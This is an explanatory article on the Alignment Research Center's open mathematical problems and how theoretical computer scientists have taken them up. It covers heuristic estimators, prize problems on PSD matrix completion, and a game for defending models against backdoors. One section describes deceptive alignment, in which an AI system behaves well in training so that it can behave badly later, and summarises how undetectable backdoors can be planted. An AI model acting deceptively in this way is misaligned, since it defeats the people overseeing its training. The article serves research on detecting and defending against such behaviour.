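# Academic Theoretical Computer Science and the Open Problems of the Alignment Research Center

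## The Alignment Research Center's problems and how theorists take up a problem

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. ARC works mainly with definitions, theorems and algorithms, and since 2022 it has published open mathematical problems that arose from that work. Several of them belong to theoretical computer science (TCS), the study of what computers can do with limited time, memory or randomness. ARC has asked academics in that field to help solve them.

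Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, as a visitor recalls in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). He has a doctorate in statistical learning theory from UC Berkeley and once ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, according to *Paul Christiano*, a profile by MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. Jacob Hilton also came from OpenAI. His MATS profile, *Jacob Hilton*, lists a doctorate in set theory and the post of executive director of ARC. Christiano took that post back in 2026, as he announced in *returning to arc*, and Hilton became vice-president of research. Eric Neyman came from Columbia, where he worked on algorithmic Bayesian epistemology, according to his MATS profile, *Eric Neyman*. He and Mark Xu wrote ARC's 2022 paper on heuristic arguments with Christiano. Later staff include Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu, Mike Winer and George Robinson, who wrote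 a 2026 paper on random networks with Hilton and Christiano. In September 2026 ARC's staff page listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Wu and Winer. It no longer listed Neyman or Xu, two of the three people who posed the earliest problem.

ARC is easily confused with two other organisations. METR, which measures what AI models can do, began as part of ARC under the name ARC Evals, according to ARC's *Researcher (expression of interest)*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, has no connection with ARC.

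A trained neural network predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights, and ARC wants to explain why, precisely enough to predict how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. In *returning to arc*, Christiano notes that he can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but cannot work out that rate from the model's internals. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the missing explanation as a string in some formal language, perhaps as long as the network itself, which an algorithm reads to estimate what the network does. ARC does not expect humans to be able to read it. Someone then has to define the language and what makes an explanation good, much as logicians had to define a formal proof. Proof is too strict a standard here, because it must rule out every coincidence. ARC therefore sought a theory of heuristic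 arguments, which make a claim plausible without proving it and which further arguments can overturn. Number theorists use such arguments constantly, and researchers can study them on small, exactly specified objects such as circuits before attempting a network. The programme rests on a bet that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. He gives less than even odds to a further bet, that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it.

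### The problems in order of date

- 2022: is there a good heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best estimate? Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, made this their main open problem.
- May 2023: how fast can one tell whether a partly filled symmetric matrix has a PSD completion, a way to fill the gaps that leaves no negative eigenvalue? Christiano (2023) posted it, with a $5,000 bounty, in ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems*.
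- May 2023: given a matrix and some entries of its product with its own transpose, how fast can one find a matrix with those entries and no negative eigenvalue? The same post offered the same sum.
- September 2024: how exactly does defending a model against backdoors (behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off) relate to learning? *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) ends on this question.
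- February 2025: whenever a reversible circuit has a certain wildly improbable property, is there short evidence for it that a fast program will accept, while rejecting all evidence for nearly every random circuit? This is the no-coincidence conjecture, from ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.
- 2025: can an algorithm that reasons from a network's structure always estimate its average output as well as random sampling does in the same time? ARC's name for a positive answer is the matching sampling principle.
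- October 2025: can a short "digest" of a training run stand in for the full record of it? Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, presented this question of Neyman's in a talk that he wrote up as *Theory and AI Alignment*.
- 2026: how accurately can an algorithm estimate the average output of a random network, on a fixed budget of arithmetic? ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes.

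A theorist needs every term in a statement to be defined before proving it, and only some of ARC's problems meet that standard. The matrix problems are ready to work on as stated. Christiano and colleagues gave six properties that a heuristic estimator should have, but labelled two of them "informal". The matching sampling principle requires the algorithm to be "mechanistic", a word that ARC admits it has not formally defined. The more precise problems are also not necessarily the ones that matter most to ARC. When it announced the 2026 contest, it said that the problems it had previously offered prizes for were either teaching exercises or less central to its agenda.

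### Circuits, evidence, NP and coNP

A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates through which bits flow from inputs to outputs. In the simplest kind, each gate computes AND, OR or NOT of the bits that reach it. Take a circuit with three input bits, x, y and z, that outputs 1 exactly when all of these conditions hold:

- x or y is 1;
- x is 0 or z is 1;
- y and z are not both 1.

An input that makes the circuit output 1 is called a satisfying assignment. The input x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 satisfies this circuit, as anybody can confirm by running those three bits through the gates. Finding it is also easy, since there are only eight inputs to try. A circuit with 300 input bits has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to try. But checking a proposed assignment still takes only one pass through the gates.

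Theorists make "easy to check" precise with polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³, where n is the length of its input. Trying every input to a circuit is not polynomial, because each extra input bit doubles the work. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have short evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. "Does this circuit have a satisfying assignment?" is in NP because the assignment is such evidence. coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose no-answers have such evidence. "Is this circuit unsatisfiable?" is in coNP because a single satisfying assignment shows that the answer is no.

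Evidence for the opposite answer is much harder to find. Suppose we add two conditions to the example: x is 0 or y is 1, and x or z is 1. Now no assignment works. We could show this by listing all eight failures, but such a list grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A shorter argument is that y and z must both be 1 whether x is 0 or 1, and the circuit forbids that. NP equals coNP if and only if every unsatisfiable circuit has a short, checkable argument that no assignment works. Nobody has settled whether this is true, and most complexity theorists expect that it isn't.

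A verifier, V, checks the evidence. It receives the circuit C and a string π, and it accepts or rejects. If NP equals coNP, there is a polynomial-time V such that for every unsatisfiable C, some short π makes V accept, and for every satisfiable C, no π does. ARC calls π the advice string. This may at first confuse complexity theorists, because textbooks call π a "certificate" or "witness" and use "advice" for a string that depends only on the length of the input. The no-coincidence conjecture has the same form, but it concerns a different property of circuits and places a weaker requirement on what V must reject.

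A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and coNP-hard if every problem in coNP does. Aaronson points out that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input makes a given neural network output 1. If an output of 1 stands for a catastrophic action, a single bad input is a short proof that the network is dangerous, but a safe network may have no short proof of its safety, just as an unsatisfiable circuit may have no short proof that it is unsatisfiable. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest networks anyone could construct. Several of ARC's problems are about random circuits or random networks, and the worst-case theorems don't settle whether those problems are hard.

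### How a problem travels in theoretical computer science

Theorists normally post a new result as a preprint before any referee has read it. The main archives are arXiv, which serves many sciences; the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity (ECCC); and the Cryptology ePrint Archive of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). A preprint establishes the date of a result, which matters if two groups have the same idea, and gives later writers something stable to cite. Posting to ECCC or the IACR archive also puts the work in front of the specialists most likely to use it. A preprint carries little endorsement, since the archives screen submissions lightly.

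Endorsement comes from refereed conferences, which in computer science play much of the role that journals play in other fields. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) and the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS) cover the whole field and have the most prestige. The Computational Complexity Conference (CCC) is narrower. Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS) favours new concepts and models, so it suits a paper whose main contribution is a definition. Hiring committees look closely at which conferences have accepted a candidate's papers. They learn less from the order of authors, because theorists list themselves alphabetically, as Christiano, Neyman and Xu did in 2022. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) followed the machine learning custom of marking joint first and joint senior authors in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently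 than sampling*.

Conference papers can be cited in more detail than blog posts. *Learning Random Quantum Circuits and the Emergence of Pseudorandomness* (2026) cites a paper by Igor Oliveira and Rahul Santhanam with its conference (CCC 2017), editor, volume, pages and permanent identifier. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) cites one paper from the ITCS 2025 proceedings the same way, but could give only the address of a blog post for the conjecture in its title. Citation databases are built around papers, so a link to a blog post may not add to anyone's citation count.

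Open problems have always circulated less formally than results. Authors list them at the end of papers, and speakers briefly present them at workshops' open-problem sessions. Theorists also post them on their blogs or on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematics where ARC posted questions about the matrix problems. Problems shared in these ways reach readers quickly, but people may not credit them to anyone, or may credit them to different people. Aaronson told his audience that Christiano had raised the no-coincidence question, whereas Dunbar and Aaronson refer their readers to Neyman. Both attributions may be fair, since the first credits the person who had the idea and the second credits the person who wrote it up. If the two had published a joint paper, later citations would have named them both.

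Theorists and ARC have both shown some interest in working together. Aaronson's central difficulty in alignment research has been that nearly all of its progress is empirical, and after a few years he still had no systematic answer to what a theorist can do there. He invited people to send him theory problems that had come up in alignment, so that his group could act as "a sort of theory consulting shop" for the field. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by an ARC researcher, describes the work on estimators as well suited to "parcelling out to academics", each of whom could take the kind of function they know best.

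### Grades of uptake, and what "outside" means

Uptake of an ARC problem is work on it, or discussion of it, by people whom ARC does not employ. It comes in five grades:

- Mention: someone names or cites the problem and adds nothing to it.
- Discussion: someone argues about whether the statement is true, well posed or worth the effort. Aaronson's scepticism about the no-coincidence conjecture, in his talk, is of this grade.
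- Partial result: someone establishes a special case, a related statement or an obstacle, perhaps only in a comment or an email. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* (2023) records three awards of $500 for contributions of this sort.
- Published paper: someone writes up work on the problem in a paper that others can cite. A preprint qualifies, although refereeing makes it stronger evidence. Angell (2024), a preprint on the matrix problems from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reaches at least this grade.
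- Solution: someone settles the problem as ARC posed it, by proof or by disproof.

The grades reflect how far a piece of work got and in what form, so a two-paragraph comment may contain better mathematics than a higher-ranked paper. A solution also might not satisfy ARC. When ARC presented the no-coincidence conjecture, it wrote that it would want to revise the statement if some clever verifier made it trivially true. Work at the low grades is easy to undercount because seminar conversations and failed attempts leave no record, and the reliability of a finding that nobody took up a problem depends on how thorough the search was.

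"Outside ARC" has three senses. In the loosest, ARC does not employ the person, which readers can usually check from the affiliation on a paper.

A stricter sense requires that the person has never been affiliated with ARC, whether as an intern, visitor or collaborator. This excludes more people than one might expect, because ARC uses such arrangements to recruit. It offers ten-week visiting positions, chiefly to graduate students and postdocs, and hopes to hire some of the visitors. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a two-week visit in December 2025, made at Winer's invitation. According to ARC, Gabe Wu had been its intern, so his undergraduate thesis on a family of estimators from ARC's programme does not count as academic uptake in this sense. A person's status can also change. Jacob Stavrianos shared one of the $500 matrix prizes in 2023, and a later post in ARC's index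 names him among ARC's researchers, visitors and collaborators.

In the third sense, work is outside if it did not depend on donors who fund alignment research. Dunbar and Aaronson's paper is outside work by employment, since they work at a university and not at ARC, but it is not outside work by funding. A footnote acknowledges a grant to Aaronson for "Computational Complexity Theory with AI Alignment" from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety since renamed Coefficient Giving.

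## 2022 to 2024: heuristic estimators and prizes for two matrix problems

### What the 2022 paper asked for

In November 2022 Christiano and colleagues asked for a program, called a heuristic estimator, that would estimate a quantity X from whatever arguments it was given. Like a proof checker, it would not have to find the arguments itself. It would always return an estimate, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict on a statement unless the proof is valid. If Alice gives a reason to expect X to be large and Bob gives a reason to expect it to be small, the estimator would have to combine the two.

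The paper's title refers to a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If we know nothing about how two quantities are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages. For example, we can use this rule to estimate how often twin primes occur, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near a large number N, about one integer in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Calculating how often x and x + 2 are both prime is extremely hard, so we treat the two events as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives 1/(ln N)². Near 10,000 that is about 1 in 85, so we expect about one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100.

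There are four such pairs, beginning with 10,007 and 10,009. Part of the gap is due to chance and part to correlations that the estimate ignored. For example, if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for this and the other known correlations raises the estimate by about 30 per cent. Sometimes a revision overturns the estimate completely. The same rule predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one of any two consecutive integers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

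Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator with six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear: the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- The estimator respects proofs. If someone can prove that X is at least 0, some argument keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments come with it.
- Irrelevant arguments leave the estimate alone.
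- So does repeating or reordering the arguments.
- If no argument connects X with Y, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

The paper labels only two of its conditions informal, those about irrelevance and independence. The authors deliberately did not require every argument to improve the estimate, because a valid argument can mislead by bad luck. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A is 1 should raise the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the estimate has got worse.

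They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and finding one was the first of three open problems. Another was to estimate how often a Boolean circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. Treating all the gates as independent isn't accurate enough. On a three-input circuit in the paper, that method gives 30/64, but the true answer is 16/64. The remaining problem was to capture as many convincing heuristic arguments as possible without also accepting spurious ones. Nobody had defined "spurious", so the authors proposed to use cases such as the twin primes, where any large revision to the accepted value would astonish experts. A good estimator should stay near that value even if an adversary adds misleading arguments. Since anyone could pass this test by writing the accepted values into the program, ARC expected to keep a private set of test cases. This problem is closer to a machine learning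 benchmark than to a conjecture, because a theorist could not prove that a candidate had succeeded.

Eight days after the paper came out, Jenner (2022) summarised it in *ARC paper* on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and noted that he had not been involved in it. Evidence of an academic response is mostly indirect. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, October 2024) reviews related work and lists no attempt by anyone outside ARC to build such an estimator since 2022. All the outside work it lists is older than the problem, except for an informal principle of Timothy Gowers's that ARC later turned into the no-coincidence conjecture. Such a review can easily miss a paper that only cites the problem in passing, but ARC would probably have mentioned a serious attempt.

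### From negative squares to missing entries

ARC's best candidate in 2022 had every property on the list except respect for proofs. It tracked some of the correlations between the values inside a calculation and treated the rest as zero, so it sometimes gave a negative estimate for a square. Christiano and colleagues gave an example with three quantities, X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, but nobody has computed the covariance c of X and Z. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2c, or −1.2 + 2c. Treating c as 0 gives an estimate of −1.2, which is impossible for the average of a square. Using 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for c gives a possible value, 0.42.

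We can put all the covariances into a symmetric matrix. Every weighted sum of the quantities has a nonnegative variance exactly when this matrix is positive semidefinite (PSD), meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. To avoid negative variances in general, an estimator that is given only some of the covariances therefore needs a PSD completion, which is a choice of the missing entries that makes the matrix PSD.

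It also needs to find one quickly. Suppose each of n quantities is a weighted sum of n independent random inputs, and let A be the matrix of weights. The covariances are then the entries of AAᵀ, the product of A and its transpose. Each entry takes about n multiplications, so computing m of them takes about nm steps. ARC wanted to handle the missing entries without using many more steps than that. Computing the whole matrix takes about n³ steps by the schoolbook method, or n^ω by the fastest known method, where ω is about 2.37. With a million quantities and ten million computed covariances, nm is 10¹³ and n³ is 10¹⁸.

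Christiano posted two questions on 3 May 2023. ARC stated them as follows, after one correction:

- *Existence of PSD completions.* Suppose we know m of the entries of an n × n matrix, among them the whole diagonal. Is there an algorithm that decides, in time Õ(nm), whether the matrix has a real, symmetric PSD completion? A proof that this is at least as hard as multiplying dense matrices, or as testing whether a full matrix is PSD, would also settle the question.
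- *Fast "approximate squaring".* Given an n × n real matrix A and a set of m = Ω(n) entries of AAᵀ, can we find, in time Õ(nm), some PSD matrix that agrees with AAᵀ in those m entries?

Here Ω(n) means at least some fixed multiple of n. The tilde in Õ means that we ignore factors that grow only as a power of the logarithm of n, the largest entry or the precision ε. ARC allowed an algorithm to treat a matrix as PSD if none of its eigenvalues was below −ε. For three months, it offered $5,000 per question for either an algorithm or a proof of hardness under any assumption already in the literature. It also promised smaller sums for partial progress or for help in "realizing we should give up on it", and co-authorship if a solution became a significant part of a paper.

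The approximate squaring question always has an answer because AAᵀ is itself PSD, but the difficulty is finding one without computing the rest of AAᵀ. In the existence question, there may be no PSD completion.

### A matrix with no completion

Consider this matrix, in which question marks stand for unknown entries:

```
  1    1    ?   -1
  1    1    1    ?
  ?    1    1    1
 -1    ?    1    1
```

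The four known entries off the diagonal link the rows in a cycle, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1. Any two neighbouring rows on the cycle, with the matching columns, form a fully known 2 × 2 block. In each block the diagonal entries are 1 and the other two are both 1 or both −1, so the eigenvalues are 0 and 2. Every fully known block is therefore PSD.

The whole matrix still has no PSD completion. The entries of a PSD matrix are the dot products of some list of vectors, one for each row. Since the diagonal entries are all 1, these vectors would have length 1, and two such vectors have dot product 1 only if they are equal. So vector 1 equals vector 2, vector 2 equals vector 3, and vector 3 equals vector 4. The dot product of vectors 1 and 4 must then be 1, but the matrix has −1 there. ARC's tolerance makes no difference, because even the best completion, which fills both gaps with 0, has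 a lowest eigenvalue of 1 − √2, about −0.41.

This contradiction appears only when we follow the cycle all the way round, so an algorithm cannot just check the fully known blocks one at a time. Mathematicians had studied the exact form of the existence question long before ARC did. Laurent's *Polynomial Instances of the Positive Semidefinite and Euclidean Distance Matrix Completion Problems* (2000) showed that the question can be answered in polynomial time if a fixed number of extra known positions would give every long cycle a shortcut. Nobody knew whether the general question was even in NP. The natural evidence for a yes answer is a completed matrix, but there might not always be one short enough to write down. ARC's version avoids that difficulty by allowing a tolerance, but its time limit is much stricter than polynomial time.

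### Why the precision mattered

Each further decimal digit of precision adds a fixed amount of work if an algorithm's running time depends on the logarithm of 1/ε, but multiplies the work by ten if the time is proportional to 1/ε. ARC asked for logarithmic dependence without explaining why, but the intended use suggests a reason. A completion with an eigenvalue of −ε still gives some weighted sums a negative variance, as low as −ε times the sum of the squared weights. For a sum of a million quantities with weights of 1 or −1, keeping that error below 1 requires an ε of about one millionth. In the earlier example with ten million known covariances, nm/ε would then be 10¹⁹, ten times the work of computing the whole matrix by the schoolbook method, so leaving entries out would save no work.

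In the discussion below ARC's announcement, Jacob Stavrianos and Som Bagchi doubted that anyone could achieve logarithmic dependence on 1/ε. They argued that a natural way to attack the existence question is to put 0 in every gap and find the lowest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. They knew two standard ways to find an extreme eigenvalue, both too slow. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix is fast at each step because most entries are 0, but the number of steps grows as a power of 1/ε. Repeatedly squaring the matrix gains precision very quickly, but each squaring is a dense matrix multiplication, which takes too long. They called this a suggestion rather than a proof, since some other completion might be easier to test.

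ARC largely came to agree with them, announcing in the same thread that it now strongly suspected the logarithmic version of the existence question was unsolvable. It offered a prize for a weaker result. The algorithm could take time mn/ε and only had to distinguish matrices with no PSD completion from those with one whose lowest eigenvalue was at least ε times its highest. ARC kept the contest open until the end of September 2023 but advised people not to start work on it.

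### What readers sent in

ARC had asked about the problem on MathOverflow before it announced the bounty, and the announcement started a separate discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. One commenter there, who sketched a method that might take time n^ω, pointed out that the discussion was now split between two sites and offered to move the comment to MathOverflow. ARC agreed that the split was a drawback. It had given the mathematicians on MathOverflow some time before posting the bounty, but didn't know how much that had helped.

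A reader found a mistake in ARC's first wording of the existence question, which did not require the diagonal entries to be known. ARC had thought one could delete any row and column whose diagonal entry was missing. The reader's counterexample was a 2 × 2 matrix with 0 and an unknown entry on its diagonal and 1 in both other places. Its determinant is −1 whatever the unknown entry is, so it has no PSD completion, yet the deletion leaves a single 0, which is PSD. ARC then changed the question to require known diagonal entries. Someone else claimed that the question was very likely NP-hard, but withdrew the claim after realising that the theorem behind it applied only to low-rank completions.

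Nobody sent a complete solution. ARC paid out $1,500 of a possible $10,000, in three awards of $500:

- Elad Hazan, a computer scientist at Princeton, solved a related problem and pointed ARC to a paper.
- Shalev Ben-David, a theorist at the University of Waterloo, found a reduction to computing the γ₂ norm of a matrix.
- Bagchi and Stavrianos shared an award for their analysis of precision.

The γ₂ norm measures how long vectors must be to write a matrix as a table of dot products. We choose one vector for each row and one for each column, so that each entry is the dot product of its row's vector and its column's vector. The norm is the smallest possible product of the longest row vector's length and the longest column vector's length. This norm can rule out a completion, as in the example above, where rows 1 and 3 and columns 2 and 4 form a fully known block with entries 1, −1, 1 and 1.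 Since the diagonal requires vectors of length 1, a completion exists only if this block has a norm of at most 1. Its norm is √2, so no completion exists. Complexity theorists had already studied the γ₂ norm for other purposes, so Ben-David's reduction connected an unfamiliar question to one they knew.

ARC mainly concluded from the contest that the problems were hard and that it had probably not missed a simple solution. It guessed that polynomial dependence on the precision was possible, but expected even that to be hard to achieve.

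### ARC drops the requirement

By the time ARC announced the awards, it no longer needed the property that had motivated the two questions. At the start of 2023 it had wanted an estimator that would never give a negative variance to any weighted sum of the quantities. Because estimates are linear, the variances for all such sums must come from a single completion of AAᵀ, and they are all nonnegative only if that completion is PSD. ARC now thought a PSD completion too difficult to compute, and concluded that the natural estimator it was looking for would not have the property.

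A result by Neyman supported the same conclusion. If a single proof shows that f(x) is at least 0 for every x, we might want the estimator, given that proof, never to return a negative estimate of f(x). Neyman proved that no fast estimator can do this and also have ARC's other desired properties, unless P equals PP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. PP contains all of NP, and it includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of a circuit's possible inputs satisfy it. If P equalled PP, then P would also equal NP, which hardly any theorist believes. ARC's post states Neyman's result without a proof.

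ARC therefore weakened the requirement, so that the estimate of f(x) must be non-negative only once the estimator has received a proof about that particular x. In the example with X, Y and Z, the estimator could keep treating the missing covariance as 0 until it received a proof that the square of X − 2Y + Z cannot be negative. It would then have to revise its completion, but the new completion might still give a negative variance to some other sum for which it had not yet received a proof.

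The contest was useful to ARC, which had offered to pay for reasons to give up, but less so to theorists who had spent the summer on the problems. Both problems were still well defined and unsolved, but ARC had closed the contest and no longer needed a solution.

### Angell's paper

The fullest response came later, on 8 January 2024, when Rico Angell of the University of Massachusetts Amherst posted a preprint that claims to achieve the polynomial dependence ARC had guessed was possible. In *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, Angell (2024) treats both questions as semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems over PSD matrices, and applies a recent algorithm to them.

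For the existence question, the algorithm looks for evidence that no completion exists. Such evidence is easy to find for the 4 × 4 matrix above. We can give each diagonal entry the weight √2, each known 1 off the diagonal the weight −1, each known −1 the weight 1, and each gap the weight 0. These weights form a PSD matrix. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives 4√2 − 8, or about −2.3, however the gaps are filled, because their weights are 0. For two PSD matrices this sum can never be negative, so the original matrix has no PSD completion. The zero weights also make the method fast, because the matrix of weights has only m non-zero entries and multiplying it by a vector takes about m steps.

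Angell's bounds compare with the prize terms as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors:

| Question | Prize terms | Angell |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of a completion | nm | the smaller of nm/ε and m/ε^(3/2) |
| Approximate squaring | nm | n²/ε² plus the smaller of nm/ε² and m/ε^(5/2) |

In a variant for approximate squaring, the algorithm stores a compressed version of the answer, and the n² in the table becomes n√m.

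Neither bound meets the original terms, as the paper's title indicates, because a factor of 1/ε is not logarithmic, but for a fixed ε both grow no faster than nm. For approximate squaring, Angell's algorithm finds a matrix that is exactly PSD but matches the known entries only to within ε. Correcting those entries lowers no eigenvalue by more than ε, which is the error that ARC allowed.

The bound for the existence question is less secure. Angell's algorithm works in rounds, and the number of rounds depends on ε and on how steep a certain function is. Angell treats the steepness as a constant. But the function includes a penalty that makes it steeper as the penalty gets larger, and the penalty must be larger than the sum of the diagonal entries, which is n if they are all 1. If the steepness grows with n, the running time can exceed nm/ε.

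The proof also compares ε with the function's minimum, but the function has no minimum when there is no completion. In the 4 × 4 example, doubling all the weights doubles the sum to about −4.7, and repeated doubling lowers it without limit. The algorithm may still work well, since any negative value it finds proves that there is no completion, but the paper's argument does not establish how long it will take.

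ARC's post about the awards came out before Angell's preprint, and the review of related work in ARC's October 2024 paper doesn't mention the preprint, so neither gives ARC's assessment of it. Angell posted the preprint about three months after the prize for an mn/ε algorithm expired, and filed it under machine learning, not algorithms or complexity. The archive lists only one version.

### Errors that nobody can predict

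ARC kept looking for properties that would define a good estimator. In the 2024 paper, Christiano, three others from ARC and one academic, Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, began from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that further arguments would raise an estimate, it should have raised the estimate already.

Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Without any information, the best estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate reaches the true sum, 78. Before the first proof is given, the estimator's expected value for its next estimate should be 90, because the digit is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it.

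The authors call this property iterated estimation. If Π is a set of arguments, Π′ is a subset of it, and G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given Π, they require that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The corresponding fact about averages in probability theory is the law of iterated expectations, which gives the paper its title. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to predict no correlation between its error about one quantity and its estimate of another, provided it has already taken into account the arguments behind that other estimate.

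Both conditions require the estimator to estimate its own output, so a program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions of that form and giving the required answer, without estimating well. The conditions also give a designer little guidance, since they don't determine the estimator's answer to any simple question.

The authors therefore tried a version that avoids self-reference. It fixes a probability distribution over problems and requires that the estimator's errors average to zero over that distribution and be uncorrelated with certain easily computed predictors. They tested this on two kinds of problem and ran into difficulties with both. For the average product of correlated normal variables, they proved that computing such an estimator is #P-hard if it has to be a linear combination of the predictors. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, such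 as finding how many inputs satisfy a circuit, and its hardest problems are at least as hard as any in NP.

The other test was the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Ordinary linear regression on three predictors produced an estimator that met the requirement, but it sometimes gave a negative estimate for a matrix with all positive entries, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural estimator built from the same predictors avoided that mistake but failed the requirement. The authors judged this approach unlikely to succeed and left open whether the principle can be formalized in a way that matches their intuition about how an estimator should behave.

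## 2024 to 2025: a backdoor-defence paper written for theorists

In September 2024, a month before its paper on iterated estimation, ARC posted *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a much more conventional piece of theory. In it, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu define a game, prove theorems about it and list what they could not prove. The paper appeared in the proceedings of ITCS 2025, a conference that favours new concepts.

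A backdoor is a change to a model that alters its behaviour on inputs with a secret trigger and almost nowhere else. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post for alignment readers, explains why the organisation cared about backdoors. In deceptive alignment, an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave badly later. Such a system resembles a backdoored model whose trigger is any clue that training is over. The post opens with this analogy, but the paper leaves alignment out of its abstract and discusses it only after all the theorems.

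In 2022 the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed how to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the model. ARC therefore gave the defender an easier task. The defender receives the model and one input, and only has to decide whether that input is the trigger.

### The game

The game concerns a class F of functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. It has four steps:

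1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger, x\*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f at x\*, but the two may disagree with probability at most ε on an input drawn from the distribution.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*. The defender can read the function's full description and see its outputs on further random inputs, and must say which pair it is.

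F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, where guessing wins half the time.

The order of the steps matters. If the attacker could choose the trigger, any two functions that differ on a single input could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was backdoored. Even a random trigger would give the attacker too much power if it were revealed before step 1. Suppose that each function in F outputs 1 on exactly one string, its special string. An attacker who already knew x\* could choose the f that outputs 1 there, and an f\* that outputs 1 on some other random string. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would see a function with a random special string and an input that almost certainly isn't it. Under the actual rules, the attacker commits to f first, and x\* almost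 certainly misses its special string. The backdoored function then has to output 1 at x\*, so the defender can reject any input on which the output is 1.

### Defence without a time limit

If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of F, which is the size d of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of outputs. ARC says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. The paper proves that the best strategy loses with probability proportional to dε, up to a maximum of one-half, which the defender can achieve by guessing. The defender can therefore win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

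The attacker can win when ε is 1/d. Suppose there are d equally likely inputs on which every pattern of outputs is possible, and f gives them a random pattern. Flipping the output at x\* changes one input in d. A random pattern with one output flipped is still random, so the defender can only guess whether the output was flipped.

When ε is smaller, the defender can train a substitute on samples from the function and check whether it agrees with the function at the given input. Since f and f\* rarely disagree, a small sample from f\* will probably look like a sample from f, and the substitute will predict what f would have done. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. For example, if d is 100 and ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of including a disagreement. With 2,000 votes, the paper's bound on the chance of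 losing is about 0.15 per cent. The strategy is adapted from work by Steve Hanneke and colleagues on poisoned training data, and its learning method takes exponential time.

### Defence in polynomial time

A class is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy can win with any desired confidence 1 − δ, provided ε is below some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ. The authors compare this with efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC learner receives random inputs labelled with the outputs of an unknown function from F, and with high probability produces a good approximation to that function. The defender can use a polynomial-time PAC learner in the voting strategy, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

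The converse fails, at least when all programs can call a shared random function, known as a random oracle. The proof uses a class of 2ⁿ functions that behave like independent random ones. No polynomial-time algorithm can learn them, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permitted f\* to choose. The authors conjecture that an ordinary class with the same property exists if one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, exist.

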